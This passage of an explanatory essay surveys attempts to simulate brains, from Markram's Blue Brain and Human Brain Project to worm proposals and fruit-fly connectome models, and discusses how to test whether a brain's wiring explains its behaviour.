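The motto of this view is Feynman's remark that he did not understand what he could not create. The words appear in Caltech Archives' photograph *Richard Feynman’s blackboard at time of his death* (1988). The remark does not imply that whoever creates a thing will understand it. Bakers, for example, made bread rise for thousands of years without knowing that yeast is alive.

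In *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, Haspel, Boyden and colleagues (2023) quote the remark to support simulating a complete worm. But they regard a model that predicts correctly as only the first step, because researchers would then have to experiment on it to find out why it works.

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg gave another reason to build in his 1984 book *Vehicles*. One of his imaginary vehicles has two light sensors, each wired to a wheel so that more light makes the wheel turn faster. When a lamp is ahead and to the left, the left sensor receives more light. If each sensor drives the wheel on its own side, the left wheel turns faster and the vehicle swerves right, away from the lamp. If the wires cross, the right wheel turns faster, and the vehicle heads for the lamp and speeds up as it gets closer. A spectator might call this aggression and look for a complicated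 cause, but the builder knows that two crossed wires produce it.

Inventing a mechanism that behaves in a certain way is much easier than working out an unknown mechanism from its behaviour. Braitenberg called this the "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention", according to *Braitenberg Vehicles*, a programmer's introduction to a simulator of his machines.

The rule supports neuro-inspired design more than it supports copying a brain. An inventor knows what each wire is for, but someone who copies a brain still has to analyse a circuit that nobody designed. Moravec made a similar argument when he cited the rule on Edge. He expected computers to simulate entire animal nervous systems within decades, which he thought would greatly speed up neurobiology. But he doubted that simulated brains would be the first machines to reach human level, because their makers would understand them too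 poorly to modify them, and fine-grained simulation would be expensive and would raise ethical problems as it approached human scale.

A copy of a brain should at least be easier to analyse than the original. Experimenters could stop it, weaken one synapse and run it again from the same state, which nobody can do with a living brain.

### Markram's case for putting everything in one model

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at EPFL in Switzerland, wanted to build a brain to bring scattered data together. Neuroscientists publish tens of thousands of papers a year, and he proposed to combine their results in a single model running from genes and molecules up to behaviour and cognition. In 2012 Smithsonian's *Building a Human Brain* reported that he called it "the Hubble telescope for the brain".

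Combining these results in a model can reveal contradictions that would go unnoticed in a library, because the parts of a model have to fit together. Suppose one laboratory finds that each of 200 cells receives 1,000 synapses from a group of 100 neighbours. Each neighbour must then supply 2,000 on average. If another laboratory has counted only 500 from each neighbour, modellers who try to use both figures will discover that at least one is wrong. Where nobody has measured a quantity, the same arithmetic can provide an estimate.

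Critics told Smithsonian that the approach would not work, or that the finished model would be no easier to understand than the brain. They also feared building the model would use up the money for the rest of neuroscience.

### A human brain within ten years

Markram founded the Blue Brain Project at EPFL in 2005, and the project used an IBM supercomputer. *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* (Frégnac and Laurent, 2014) describes Blue Brain's original aim as simulating a column of rat cortex with about 100,000 neurons.

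On 22 July 2009 he told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that he could simulate the human brain within ten years, and that he would then send a hologram to talk to the audience. *The Human Brain Project Hasn’t Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019), an article in The Atlantic, reported at the deadline that he had not succeeded. The forecast would have been extraordinary even if the rat column had been complete. Going from 100,000 neurons to 86 billion takes almost 20 doublings, or one every six months for ten years, and a human brain is much more than a large number of rat columns.

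A few months after the talk, Dharmendra Modha of IBM announced that his team had simulated a brain on the scale of a cat's. Markram wrote to IBM's chief technical officer calling the work a "hoax". Modha's neurons had cell bodies and simplified spikes but no branches, while Markram's had detailed dendrites and ion channels. Markram thought anything simpler should not be called a simulation.

Terry Sejnowski, a computational neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, pointed out in Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* that neither model had senses or any means of movement. Both also lacked essential structures outside the cortex, including the cerebellum, the amygdala and the spinal cord. Their activity resembled sleep or epilepsy far more than the behaviour of a cat. He expected that even a simulation with as many neurons as a human brain would at best be like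 a baby's brain, or perhaps a psychotic one.

This is a serious criticism of the models as tests of intelligence. A network that receives no questions and can give no answers cannot pass or fail a test, however realistic its neurons are. The criticism is weaker against simulation in general, because modellers can add senses and muscles, as Spaun's designers did in a simple form two years later. Sejnowski was optimistic about building devices on the brain's principles, and suggested that Modha and Markram compare their models directly to find out how much brain function the simpler neurons lose.

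In Scientific American's *Artificial brains are imminent...not!*, the science writer John Horgan compared the simulations to the plastic brains that neuroscientists keep on their desks, which have all the right parts but do nothing. His main objection was that modellers do not know what to include and what to leave out. Someone who wants to build first can reply that building would reveal this, since a team could compare versions with and without a given feature. But the comparison needs a task that one version can do better than the other, and in 2010 neither group had one.

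### The Human Brain Project and its critics

On 23 January 2013 the European Commission chose Markram's Human Brain Project as one of two research programmes that would each receive about €1 billion over ten years, according to National Geographic's *Will We Ever… Simulate the Brain?* The project started that October. In its grant proposal, it promised computing infrastructure for a worldwide effort "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain", as quoted in the European Commission's review, *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024).

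The headline sum was misleading. Frégnac and Laurent explain that the Commission was to provide about €430 million for the core team. Most of the rest depended on scientists around Europe raising money from other sources and then applying to join.

The two neuroscientists also objected on scientific grounds, arguing that a large simulation makes little sense unless data constrain it and researchers use it to test precise hypotheses. The Human Brain Project had no detailed map of the connections within and between brain areas, and it had not formulated any biological hypotheses for its simulations to test. Supporters often compared the project with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Frégnac and Laurent replied that physicists at CERN collect new data to test carefully constructed hypotheses, whereas the project mostly planned to process existing data.

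In 2014 the Human Brain Project's leaders decided to drop its cognitive neuroscience programme, and with it 18 laboratories. On 7 July neuroscientists published the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014), which called the project's approach overly narrow and asked for an independent review of its science and management. The signatories, who numbered more than 750 by September, pledged not to apply for the project's partner projects if the Commission refused. One of them, Zach Mainen of the Champalimaud Neuroscience Programme in Portugal, said in Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project* that the project had no realistic plan for understanding how the brain works.

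Much of this quarrel was about money and control, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of how many neuroscientists rejected simulation. Markram's explanation was that some of them were not ready to unite behind a single vision. In February 2015 the project's board voted to replace the three-person executive committee that included him. A 27-member mediation committee recommended that the project set fewer, more achievable goals and bring back cognitive neuroscience.

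On the science, Markram's critics wanted hypotheses and measurements before a giant model, while he expected to learn from the model which hypotheses and measurements were worth having. John Ngai, who directs the American BRAIN Initiative, later defended large projects that gather data without a hypothesis, arguing that the steps towards a major goal are often uncertain. But his programme concentrates on tools for measuring brains, so he was not defending a simulation built before the measurements.

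### A third of a cubic millimetre of rat

Blue Brain's best-known result is a model of 0.29 cubic millimetres of cortex from a two-week-old rat, published in October 2015 in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues). The model covers part of the area that receives touch signals from the hind limb. It contains about 31,000 neurons of 207 types, classified by shape and electrical behaviour, with about 8 million connections and 37 million synapses.

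Nobody had measured most of this. The team recorded from and stained more than 14,000 neurons in slices of rat brain. Of these, 2,052 were clear enough for experts to classify by shape, and the team could reconstruct 1,009 digitally. It repaired these shapes and made copies with small variations until it had enough to fill the volume. Each reconstructed cell therefore stands for about 30 in the model.

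The program used rules to determine the connections between neurons. It placed the cells at the densities that anatomists had measured in each layer and identified where the branches of one cell came close to those of another. It then kept only enough of these contacts to match known figures, such as the typical number of synapses in a connection. Fewer than one in a hundred of the almost one billion possible ordered pairs of neurons ended up connected.

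Markram and colleagues then compared the model with experimental results they had not used to build it. It reproduced a range of findings from brain slices and living animals without having its settings adjusted to fit them. They also found that the simulated tissue could switch sharply between synchronous activity, in which many cells fire together, and asynchronous activity, in which they fire more independently.

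This is good evidence for Markram's claim that modellers can fill gaps in sparse data by using the ways the data depend on one another. It provides very little evidence about intelligence, because the tissue performs no task and a human brain has nearly three million times as many neurons.

Cutting a piece out of a brain also leaves its cells without most of their inputs. *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity* describes a later version with 211,712 neurons, which still lacked most of their synapses because those come from regions outside the model. The modellers replaced the missing signals with random input to every cell. They set its strength using a procedure from *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026), which adjusts the input until the cells fire at low, lifelike rates and respond realistically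 to a brief touch of a whisker. This is a sensible repair, but the realistic whisker response is no longer a prediction, because the modellers tuned the network to produce it.

### What remained when the projects ended

The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 without achieving its goal of simulating the whole human brain. The project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* gives the total funding as €607 million, including contributions from partners. The European Union supplied €406 million of this, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*.

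The Human Brain Project did produce useful results. Its atlas maps more than 200 regions of the human brain, and one group built a model of part of the hippocampus with about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses. Doctors in 11 French hospitals recruited 356 people with epilepsy to test whether personalised brain models can help surgeons find where seizures begin. EBRAINS, an online platform with more than 1,000 datasets and about 250 models, received another €38 million from the Commission in 2024. Pipa and colleagues praise these results warmly, but say the work of linking the brain's smallest parts to behaviour is still in its early phase. Frégnac, who had joined the project despite his doubts, said he saw only "bits of the brain".

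Blue Brain continued until the end of 2024 and declared its mission accomplished. By then the mission was to build a reference model of the mouse brain and the software needed to construct it. Blue Brain Project's *Press Resources* reports that the project modelled 70 million neurons and 88 billion synapses. Its *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* explains that the models represent average tissue rather than any particular mouse, and that they are simpler for regions where less is known. According to the project's home page, an independent foundation has offered the tools to other researchers since 2025.

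This was impressive engineering, but it was far from a hologram that could hold a conversation. The two projects showed that Markram's schedule was wrong by a wide margin. They also showed how much a team can reconstruct from incomplete data. Neither project produced a complete simulated brain, so they couldn't test whether one would be intelligent.

### Starting with a worm

Haspel and colleagues still want to build, but to start with an animal small enough for researchers to measure everything the model needs. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. OpenWorm, an earlier attempt to simulate it, had to rely on published data collected for other purposes. Haspel and colleagues admire the attempt and conclude that data were "the limiting factor all along".

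They propose to treat each neuron as a function that turns the activity of other cells into an output. To find these functions, experimenters would use light to activate a few neurons at a time while a microscope recorded the rest. The worm has 302 neurons, so there are 302 × 301, or about 90,000, ordered pairs in which one cell might affect another. They estimate needing around 900,000 seconds of recording, for example ten seconds from each of 90,000 worms. One automated set-up could process about 50,000 worms a year, so the recording would take a little under two years. The estimate is very uncertain, because nobody knows how complicated a worm's neurons are.

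Programmers would then connect the 302 functions to a simulated body in a simulated environment. To succeed, the model would have to crawl forwards and backwards, turn, feed, lay eggs, mate, and respond to new stimuli and interference as real worms do. Simulated worms should also vary from one another about as much as living ones do.

The list leaves out learning because the planned recordings are too short to capture it. So even complete success would not show that a simulated nervous system can acquire new abilities, as any human-level intelligence would have to.

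### When a build counts as an experiment

Running a large brain model is an experiment if the model could turn out to be wrong and its builders have said in advance what would count as wrong. Otherwise, it is a demonstration. Stating this in advance matters especially for brain models because they have so many adjustable settings. A team that can change them after seeing the result can make a bad model agree with almost any result.

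Researchers usually guard against chance matches by comparing the model with recordings that weren't used to build it. Suppose a team tries 1,000 versions of a wrong model, and each has a 1 per cent chance of matching a given recording by luck. About ten will match, and any of them would look convincing on its own. If the team then tests those ten on a second, independent recording, the chance that at least one matches again is about 10 per cent. The 2015 rat model passed a test of this kind, but only for tissue activity.

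A model can match recordings and still get the causes wrong. Suppose neuron C excites both A and B, and A always fires slightly before B. A model in which A excites B and C does nothing to B will fit the recordings well. If an experimenter silences A, the model predicts that B will stop firing, but in the animal, B keeps firing. Haspel and colleagues therefore emphasize interfering with neurons. When they tried to recover the connections of a simulated network of 100 neurons, longer recordings improved their predictions somewhat, while artificial stimulation improved them dramatically. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* recommends a similar test for worm models, in which researchers remove an ion channel or stimulate a neuron in both the model and a living worm, then compare the results.

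Even a model that predicts the effects of interference may succeed for reasons other than its measured wiring. To check this, modellers can run the test again on a rewired control, which has the same number of neurons and connections but shuffles which neurons connect to which. If the shuffled network behaves just like the original, the measured wiring does not explain the behaviour. *Cliques of Neurons Bound into Cavities Provide a Missing Link* used three kinds of random network with the same size and connection probability as Blue Brain's rat circuits, each removing different biological constraints. Claims that a worm's or a fly's behaviour follows from its connectome depend heavily on this comparison.

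An experiment on intelligence also needs tasks, preferably ones the designers did not have in mind when they built the model. Spaun, with its simple neurons, was closer to such an experiment than the far more detailed model of rat cortex, because Spaun gives answers that can be wrong.

### A working copy that nobody understands

The makers of an artificial brain that passed all these tests might still be unable to explain it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, showed how this can happen, using a machine that engineers understand completely. They studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. A nearly identical chip ran the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope, traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors, and written a simulation accurate enough to run the original games.

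Jonas and Kording treated the chip as a brain and three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours. They could record every transistor at every moment, which no neuroscientist can do with the neurons in a human brain. They then applied standard neuroscience methods to see whether these would reveal what any computer engineering student knows about the chip, such as that it fetches instructions, holds numbers in registers and adds them.

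First they disabled transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 were each essential to some games but not to others. These transistors help with simple operations, such as adding two digits, that one game needs while starting up and another does not. But a neuroscientist might conclude from the results that some of them are specifically for Donkey Kong.

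Other methods were misleading in similar ways. A few transistors switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the last dot on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, but the chip has only one physical type. A method for finding shared patterns in the activity of all the transistors did pick out the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. These are real parts of the chip's design, but knowing about them does not explain how the processor computes.

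Jonas and Kording acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Unlike the chip, a brain is noisy, adapts to damage and contains hundreds of kinds of neuron. The study examined only the start of three games. Disabling transistors might have been much more informative if the chip had run simpler programs that repeated one operation. The study also used standard methods, and better ones may reveal more. But most of the differences between the chip and a brain should make the chip easier to understand, so the failure to understand it is still a warning.

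The lesson for neuroscience is that complete data and a perfect simulation are not enough to understand how a system works. The study is more encouraging for the emulation argument, because the simulation ran the games whether or not anyone could interpret its activity. But its makers knew exactly how the chip was wired and how a single transistor behaved, and nobody knows a brain's wiring or the behaviour of a single neuron that precisely.

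Kording is also an author of the worm proposal, and the two papers are compatible. The proposal relies on interference at a scale that few nervous systems allow, and it includes plans for further experiments on the working model. Building the model would then provide something to analyse, but the analysis, Braitenberg's uphill part, would still have to be done.

### What a failed build would refute

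Suppose a team wants to know whether point neurons are detailed enough, so it builds a human-scale model out of them, gives it senses and years of training, and gets only babble. Point neurons may be too simple. But the wiring or the synapse strengths could also be wrong, the neuromodulators might not work properly, the training could be inadequate, or the software could have serious errors. The team would know that the model has at least one of these problems, but not which.

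Some invented numbers show how little the team might learn. Say that it begins with even odds that point neurons are enough, and that each of the other five assumptions has an independent 80 per cent chance of being true. All five are then true only 33 per cent of the time, so the build will fail 67 per cent of the time even if point neurons are enough. If they are not enough, it will always fail. After a failure, the probability that point neurons are enough is

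(0.5 × 0.67) / (0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.40

so it has fallen only from 50 to 40 per cent. If the team had checked the other five assumptions so well that each was 99 per cent certain, the same failure would have reduced it to about 5 per cent. This is the best reason to start with small animals. Researchers can check a worm's wiring and compare the model with thousands of living worms, so a failure there would tell them much more.

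Human-scale attempts so far have not been very informative. Schons reports that in 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons for about five minutes of biological time. But they inferred the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and had to guess much of the rest. So the model's failure to think doesn't show what an accurate copy would do.

Builders could abuse this reasoning by blaming every failure on some missing detail. Chalmers's definition of emulation makes that easy, since a model that does not behave like a person never counts as an emulation. They can prevent this by stating beforehand which level of detail they expect to be enough and how accurate the other parts must be. If the model meets those conditions and still fails, that level of detail is not enough, though a more detailed model might succeed.

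No single failure could show that human-level artificial brains are impossible in principle. A long series of failures might come close, if each more detailed model matched living brains in every measurement but still lacked the same ability. But one artificial brain that could do the full range of human mental tasks would prove that human-level artificial brains are possible, even if its builders had no idea why it worked.

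## How much behaviour follows from a brain's wiring

Nobody has built a human-scale brain model from a real map of the connections between neurons, but several teams have modelled worm and fly brains this way. Their models are the best test so far of how much a brain's wiring determines what the brain does. If the wiring determines most of it, a good enough microscope could provide most of the data needed to build an artificial brain. Otherwise, modellers will also have to measure how living neurons behave, which is much harder.

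### A worm with 302 neurons

Biologists have had a wiring map of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) tested how well such maps predict how signals travel. The team bred worms whose neurons become active under purple light and glow more brightly when active. A focused laser activated one neuron every 30 seconds while a microscope recorded the others in the worm's head. The team used 113 worms that were awake but unable to crawl, and measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, counting each direction separately. This was about two-thirds of all the pairs in the head.

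In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%, activating the first neuron changed the second's activity reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. Signals often reached the second neuron through other neurons, so the number of synapses between two cells predicted the effect poorly. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network. They took the connection strengths from the map, used gene activity to estimate which connections excite and which inhibit, and activated the same neurons in the simulation.

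Pairs with a larger predicted response tended to have a larger measured one, but the simulation scored below 0 on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average response for every pair. Fitting the strengths and signs to the measurements improved the score, but agreement was still poor.

One reason is that some signals do not travel along the wiring. Neurons also release small proteins called neuropeptides, which diffuse through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptor. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet many neurons responded when the laser activated it. The team looked closely at three cell types, and their responses shrank or vanished in worms with a mutation that disrupts this release. The team found 53 other pairs that may communicate only in this way. Such signals can arrive in under a second, fast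 enough to do the job of an ordinary synapse.

The engineered worms crawled at only about 13% of normal speed when free, and the simulation relied on assumptions that may be wrong. But some of the mismatch does not depend on the simulation, since many directly connected pairs of neurons reliably showed no response. Diffusion also works well in an animal a millimetre long but may be slower or weaker in a large brain, so this particular problem may be smaller for mammals than for the worm.

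Models of the worm *C. elegans* remain limited. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, OpenWorm reproduces basic crawling but not learning or navigation by chemicals or temperature. Its neurons drive the body but receive no feedback from it. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a model of the neurons that control forward and backward crawling. Without input, the model settles into a state that favours forward crawling.

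Randi and colleagues' measurements also predicted the activity of undisturbed worms better than either the synapse counts or the simulation did. This is a good argument for the large stimulation study that Haspel and colleagues have proposed.

### A fly brain in a computer

The fruit fly has more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm, yet models based on the fly's wiring have done better. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons of the adult brain as identical leaky integrate-and-fire units. The wiring map supplied the number of synapses in each connection. Software predicted from microscope images which chemical each neuron releases, and therefore whether it excites or inhibits other neurons.

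The voltage v leaks away as in any such neuron, and the input from other neurons, g, fades as well:

τₘ · dv/dt = −(v − v₀) + g  and  τₛ · dg/dt = −g

Here v₀ is the resting voltage, and the time constants τₘ and τₛ are 20 and 5 milliseconds. When a spike arrives through a connection with n synapses, g immediately rises or falls by 0.275n millivolts. Shiu and colleagues took everything except the 0.275 from maps and earlier studies.

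According to the equations, a neuron's voltage peaks about 9 milliseconds after a spike arrives, at about 16% of the jump in g. A spike through ten synapses therefore raises the voltage by only 0.43 millivolts. The threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, so a resting neuron fires only if spikes reach about 160 of its excitatory synapses at nearly the same time.

The team activated the neurons that taste sugar and watched MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube. At moderate stimulation, MN9 fired in every simulation. When the team shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in 1 of 100.

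They then compared the model with living flies, using light to activate 106 types of neuron one at a time. The model predicted that 11 types would make the proboscis extend, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did. So 95% of the predictions were correct, though always predicting "no" would have been right 87% of the time. Of all 164 predictions that the team could test, 91% were correct. Excluding this experiment, the figure was 84%.

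In one of the successes, the model predicted that a class of taste neurons called Ir94e would suppress feeding, and in real flies they did. Researchers had thought these neurons attracted flies to low levels of salt, so this result is much better evidence for the model than if it had reproduced what they already knew.

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) combined the wiring with training. Its model of the fly's motion-detecting circuits has 45,669 neurons of 64 types. The connectome determined which neurons connect and the relative strengths of many connections, leaving 734 unknown settings, such as how quickly each type of cell responds. The team chose these by training the network to work out how things move in video clips, without using any recordings from flies.

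The trained models agreed with neural recordings from 26 earlier studies on most points. Together, they correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light or to darkness. They also identified the cells known to respond to movement in particular directions. Both the wiring and the training were necessary for this. Models with the real wiring but random settings still predicted the preference for light or darkness well, but they predicted preferred directions poorly.

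A brain's wiring and its task can leave some doubt about what an individual neuron does. Among fifty networks with the same wiring and the same training, some had a cell type called T4c that responded most strongly to upward movement, as it does in real flies. In others, T4c responded most strongly to downward movement or had no preference. The networks that matched real flies had an average task error of 5.30, only slightly lower than the 5.32 and 5.36 of the other two groups.

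### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up that hopes to emulate human brains, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, called it "a real uploaded animal" with 91% behaviour accuracy. Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained how it worked. The system repeats four steps:

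1. An event in the virtual world, such as touching sugar or gathering dust, activates the matching sensory neurons in Shiu and colleagues' brain model.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. A program reads a few output neurons and converts their activity into simple commands, such as going forward or grooming.
4. Controllers in NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body, carry out the commands for 15 milliseconds. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the cycle starts again.

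For walking, the program reads forward speed from a type of neuron called oDN1 and steering from two others, DNa01 and DNa02. A separate controller, which engineers had already trained to imitate walking flies, then moves each leg. For grooming, the brain model activates neurons known to trigger it, and a pre-trained controller again performs the movements. Activity in the neuron MN9 triggers feeding. The visual system's activity is prominent in the video but hardly affected the behaviour, and Eon itself calls it somewhat "decorative".

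In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, its equivalent of a spinal cord, turn such commands into movement. Eon's model has none of them. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script could replace the brain model and produce much the same video. The script would make the body groom when dusty, feed on sugar and otherwise walk forward.

This is a strong objection, because Eon reported no test with a rewired brain that could answer it. The 91% is also the figure Shiu and colleagues had reported for their model without a body, and Eon's technical account describes no separate test of the virtual fly's behaviour. That account is much more careful than the announcement. It says the team chose the links between brain and body by hand, somewhat arbitrarily, and that the results do not prove that structure alone is enough to reproduce everything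 a fly does.

Training can hide how much a brain's wiring contributes to behaviour. One team connected a worm's connectome to a simulated fly body through a trained decoder, and the body walked like a fly. Worms have no legs, so the ability to walk almost certainly came from the decoder's training rather than the worm's wiring.

### A brain and nerve cord with no training

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, used no trained parts in either the network or its links to the body. Their network, based on a map of one female fly's brain and nerve cord, has 172,433 neurons and 35.7 million synapses. Every setting comes from Shiu and colleagues' model.

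The team first tested 15 pathways with known roles in real flies, using success criteria written down in advance. To pass, a pathway had to carry a signal to its target, meet a criterion based on the animal's behaviour, and stop working when the team rewired the network. Seven passed. For example, sugar activated MN9, bitter tastes suppressed that response, and neurons that detect approaching objects activated the giant fibre, which triggers an escape jump.

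Of the other eight pathways, four failed outright and four gave partial or conditional results. The share of a target's input synapses that a pathway supplied explains many of the successes and failures. Pathways that supplied at least about 2% could activate an identified target, but those that supplied 0.03% or less could not.

The team then put the network in the NeuroMechFly body and had 20 virtual flies search nine arenas containing 32 odour sources, most of them behind walls. The flies differed only in their random inputs and starting conditions. On average they reached 95% of the sources, compared with 18% for flies with a rewired network and 7% for a random walk at the same speed. The team also replayed the leg commands from successful runs after turning the fly by 30 degrees and cutting off its senses. These replays reached 2% of the sources, while flies that started at the same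 angle and could still sense their surroundings reached 94%.

Two fixed rules connect the network to the body and account for much of the behaviour. The input rule sets how fast the smell neurons on each side fire, according to the odour there, and treats darkness in the upper part of the view as an approaching object. The output rule sets step size from the firing of the leg motor neurons, while the body model supplies the stepping rhythm.

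The output rule also calculates the turn towards an odour. A program compares the odour on the two sides directly, without using the network, and multiplies the difference by a number called the valence. This comes from the mushroom body, a part of the insect brain involved in learning about smells. It is the activity of output neurons that promote approach minus the activity of those that promote avoidance. When the valence is positive, the program multiplies the steps on the side with the stronger smell by

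1 − 0.8 × e × valence

where e runs from 0 to 1 and measures the difference between the sides. The program never lets the result fall below 0.3. The real wiring gives a valence of about 1.41, so a large difference cuts those steps to 30% of their normal size and the fly turns sharply. The rewired network gives 0.11, which leaves them at 91%, and the fly hardly turns.

The connectome therefore supplies one number, the valence, which determines whether the fly turns towards or away from the smell and how sharply. It does not compute where the odour is. In a simpler arena with three sources, flies whose mushroom body the team had disabled reached none. When the team fixed the valence at 1.44, the same flies reached all three, and rewired flies averaged 2.55. So for this task a constant could replace nearly everything the real wiring contributed. The result still shows that the measured connections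 carry a strong signal through several layers of neurons and that shuffling them almost eliminates it, but it is much weaker evidence that the network can navigate.

### A code that was too dense, and a learned aversion

Smell signals reach the mushroom body through about 4,500 neurons called Kenyon cells. In a real fly, only 5 to 10% of them respond to a given odour, so different odours activate mostly different cells. In the model, 68% responded, and nearly all of the 5% most active for one odour were also among the most active for another.

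Minnick and colleagues traced the problem to a loop between the neurons that carry odour signals to the mushroom body and certain neighbours. The two groups excite each other, so the activity continues after the odour has gone. When the team reduced the output of one class of these neighbours to 15% of its original strength, a typical odour activated about 7% of the Kenyon cells.

They also tested whether the virtual fly could learn to avoid an odour. In real flies, dopamine released during an unpleasant experience weakens synapses between active Kenyon cells and the output neurons that promote approach. The team added a rule to reproduce this weakening and supplied the dopamine signal themselves. Before training, all 20 virtual flies reached the odour. After training, its valence had fallen to −0.33, so the flies turned away and none reached it.

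But the flies had not learned to connect the odour with the unpleasant signal. The signal alone had almost the same effect, because most Kenyon cells were firing even without an odour. With the weaker loop, flies that received the signal and the odour together avoided the odour, while all 20 that received only the signal still approached it. This is associative learning, and it came from a connectome with one correction and one added rule.

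### Whether the exact wiring matters

The low score of the rewired flies depends partly on how the team rewired them. A common method swaps the ends of two connections, so that if A connected to B and C to D, A now connects to D and C to B. Every neuron keeps the same number of inputs and outputs but gets new partners. Doing this throughout a brain will connect some smell neurons directly to neurons that control movement.

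*Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (Park, 2026) found that these shortcuts can reverse a result. Park compressed the fly connectome into 512 groups of neurons and 1,000 Kenyon cells, and used it as the brain of simulated animals that searched for food. Populations with real and rewired brains evolved separately for 600 generations. Mutations could change connection strengths, neuron sensitivity and how the neurons' output controlled movement.

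By the end, the animals with the real wiring scored about 0.2 lower than those with ordinary rewired brains. For comparison, they scored about 2.4 in a related experiment. In the real wiring, only 0.012% of the smell neurons' output goes directly to the neurons that command movement. Rewiring had raised this to more than 10%. When Park added such direct shortcuts to the real wiring, its score rose by 0.44, and all ten repetitions improved. Rewiring the same kinds of connection without creating shortcuts made almost no difference.

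Park then used a fairer control, which kept every connection leaving a sensory group or entering a movement group and shuffled only the rest. The real wiring did no better than this shuffled wiring. The average differences for two methods of shuffling were +0.002 and −0.074, within the 0.10 margin Park had set for counting results as equivalent.

Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, also found that an apparent advantage of real wiring disappeared, in this case in Lappalainen and colleagues' visual model. The network with the real wiring seemed to learn faster than a random one, but both had started from settings that suited the real wiring. When the networks started on equal terms and the control kept each neuron's number of connections, their errors were almost identical. This is weaker evidence than Park's, because training lasted only 5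 to 10 steps and the swaps used to rewire the control left at least two-thirds of the connections in place.

*Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) describes an earlier study of the circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing. After training, the real wiring held a direction more accurately than 24 of 30 rewired versions, too few to rule out chance.

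The real wiring does have a clear advantage in one test of untrained networks. In *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used wiring maps from two male flies to simulate the circuits that move the legs. Many rewired networks produced rhythms as strong as those of the real networks. But walking also requires opposing muscles to alternate, with one bending a joint and the other then straightening it. On a scale where 1 is perfect alternation, the two real networks scored about 0.31 and 0.17. No rewired version of the first scored above 0.15, and none of the second scored above 0.09.

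Guan and colleagues found the likely cause in the wiring. In the real networks, neurons that excite one muscle group also tend to inhibit the opposing group, often through another neuron. None of the rewired networks had this pattern. When the team moved inputs from one muscle group to the opposing group, the alternation disappeared, even though the total input to each motor neuron hardly changed.

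| Work | What could adapt | Real wiring compared with rewired wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Minnick and colleagues | nothing | reached far more odour sources |
| Guan and colleagues | three overall settings, chosen separately for each network | better coordination, but no stronger rhythm |
| Dhiman | 734 settings, over 5 to 10 training steps | no clear difference |
| Park | connections, sensitivities and outputs, over 600 generations | no better when the control avoided shortcuts |

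These results are compatible because tests of untrained networks check whether the wiring produces a behaviour by itself, while Park's experiment tests whether it is a better starting point for evolution. A shuffled network may do nothing useful at first and still become just as good once evolution has adjusted its connection strengths and outputs.

The untrained test also favours the real wiring. Shiu and colleagues had chosen the strength of a single synapse so that sugar would activate MN9 in the real network. Minnick and colleagues used the same value in their rewired network, whose mushroom body was almost silent. Some of the gap between 95% and 18% may therefore come from a poor setting rather than the loss of particular connections. Park adjusted every network to the same average activity before evolution began. Guan and colleagues tried 132 combinations of settings for each network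 and kept the best, so their result is stronger evidence that the exact wiring matters, though for a narrower ability.

A fair control may also have to limit the length of the connections. In *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026), ordinary rewiring gave the fly's brain much more total wiring than the real one has. Long connections let signals spread quickly, so a rewired brain may gain speed from wiring that a real fly could not fit in its head or maintain. Each control tests only the features it scrambles, so no single control can show whether wiring matters in general.

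### What a wiring map leaves out

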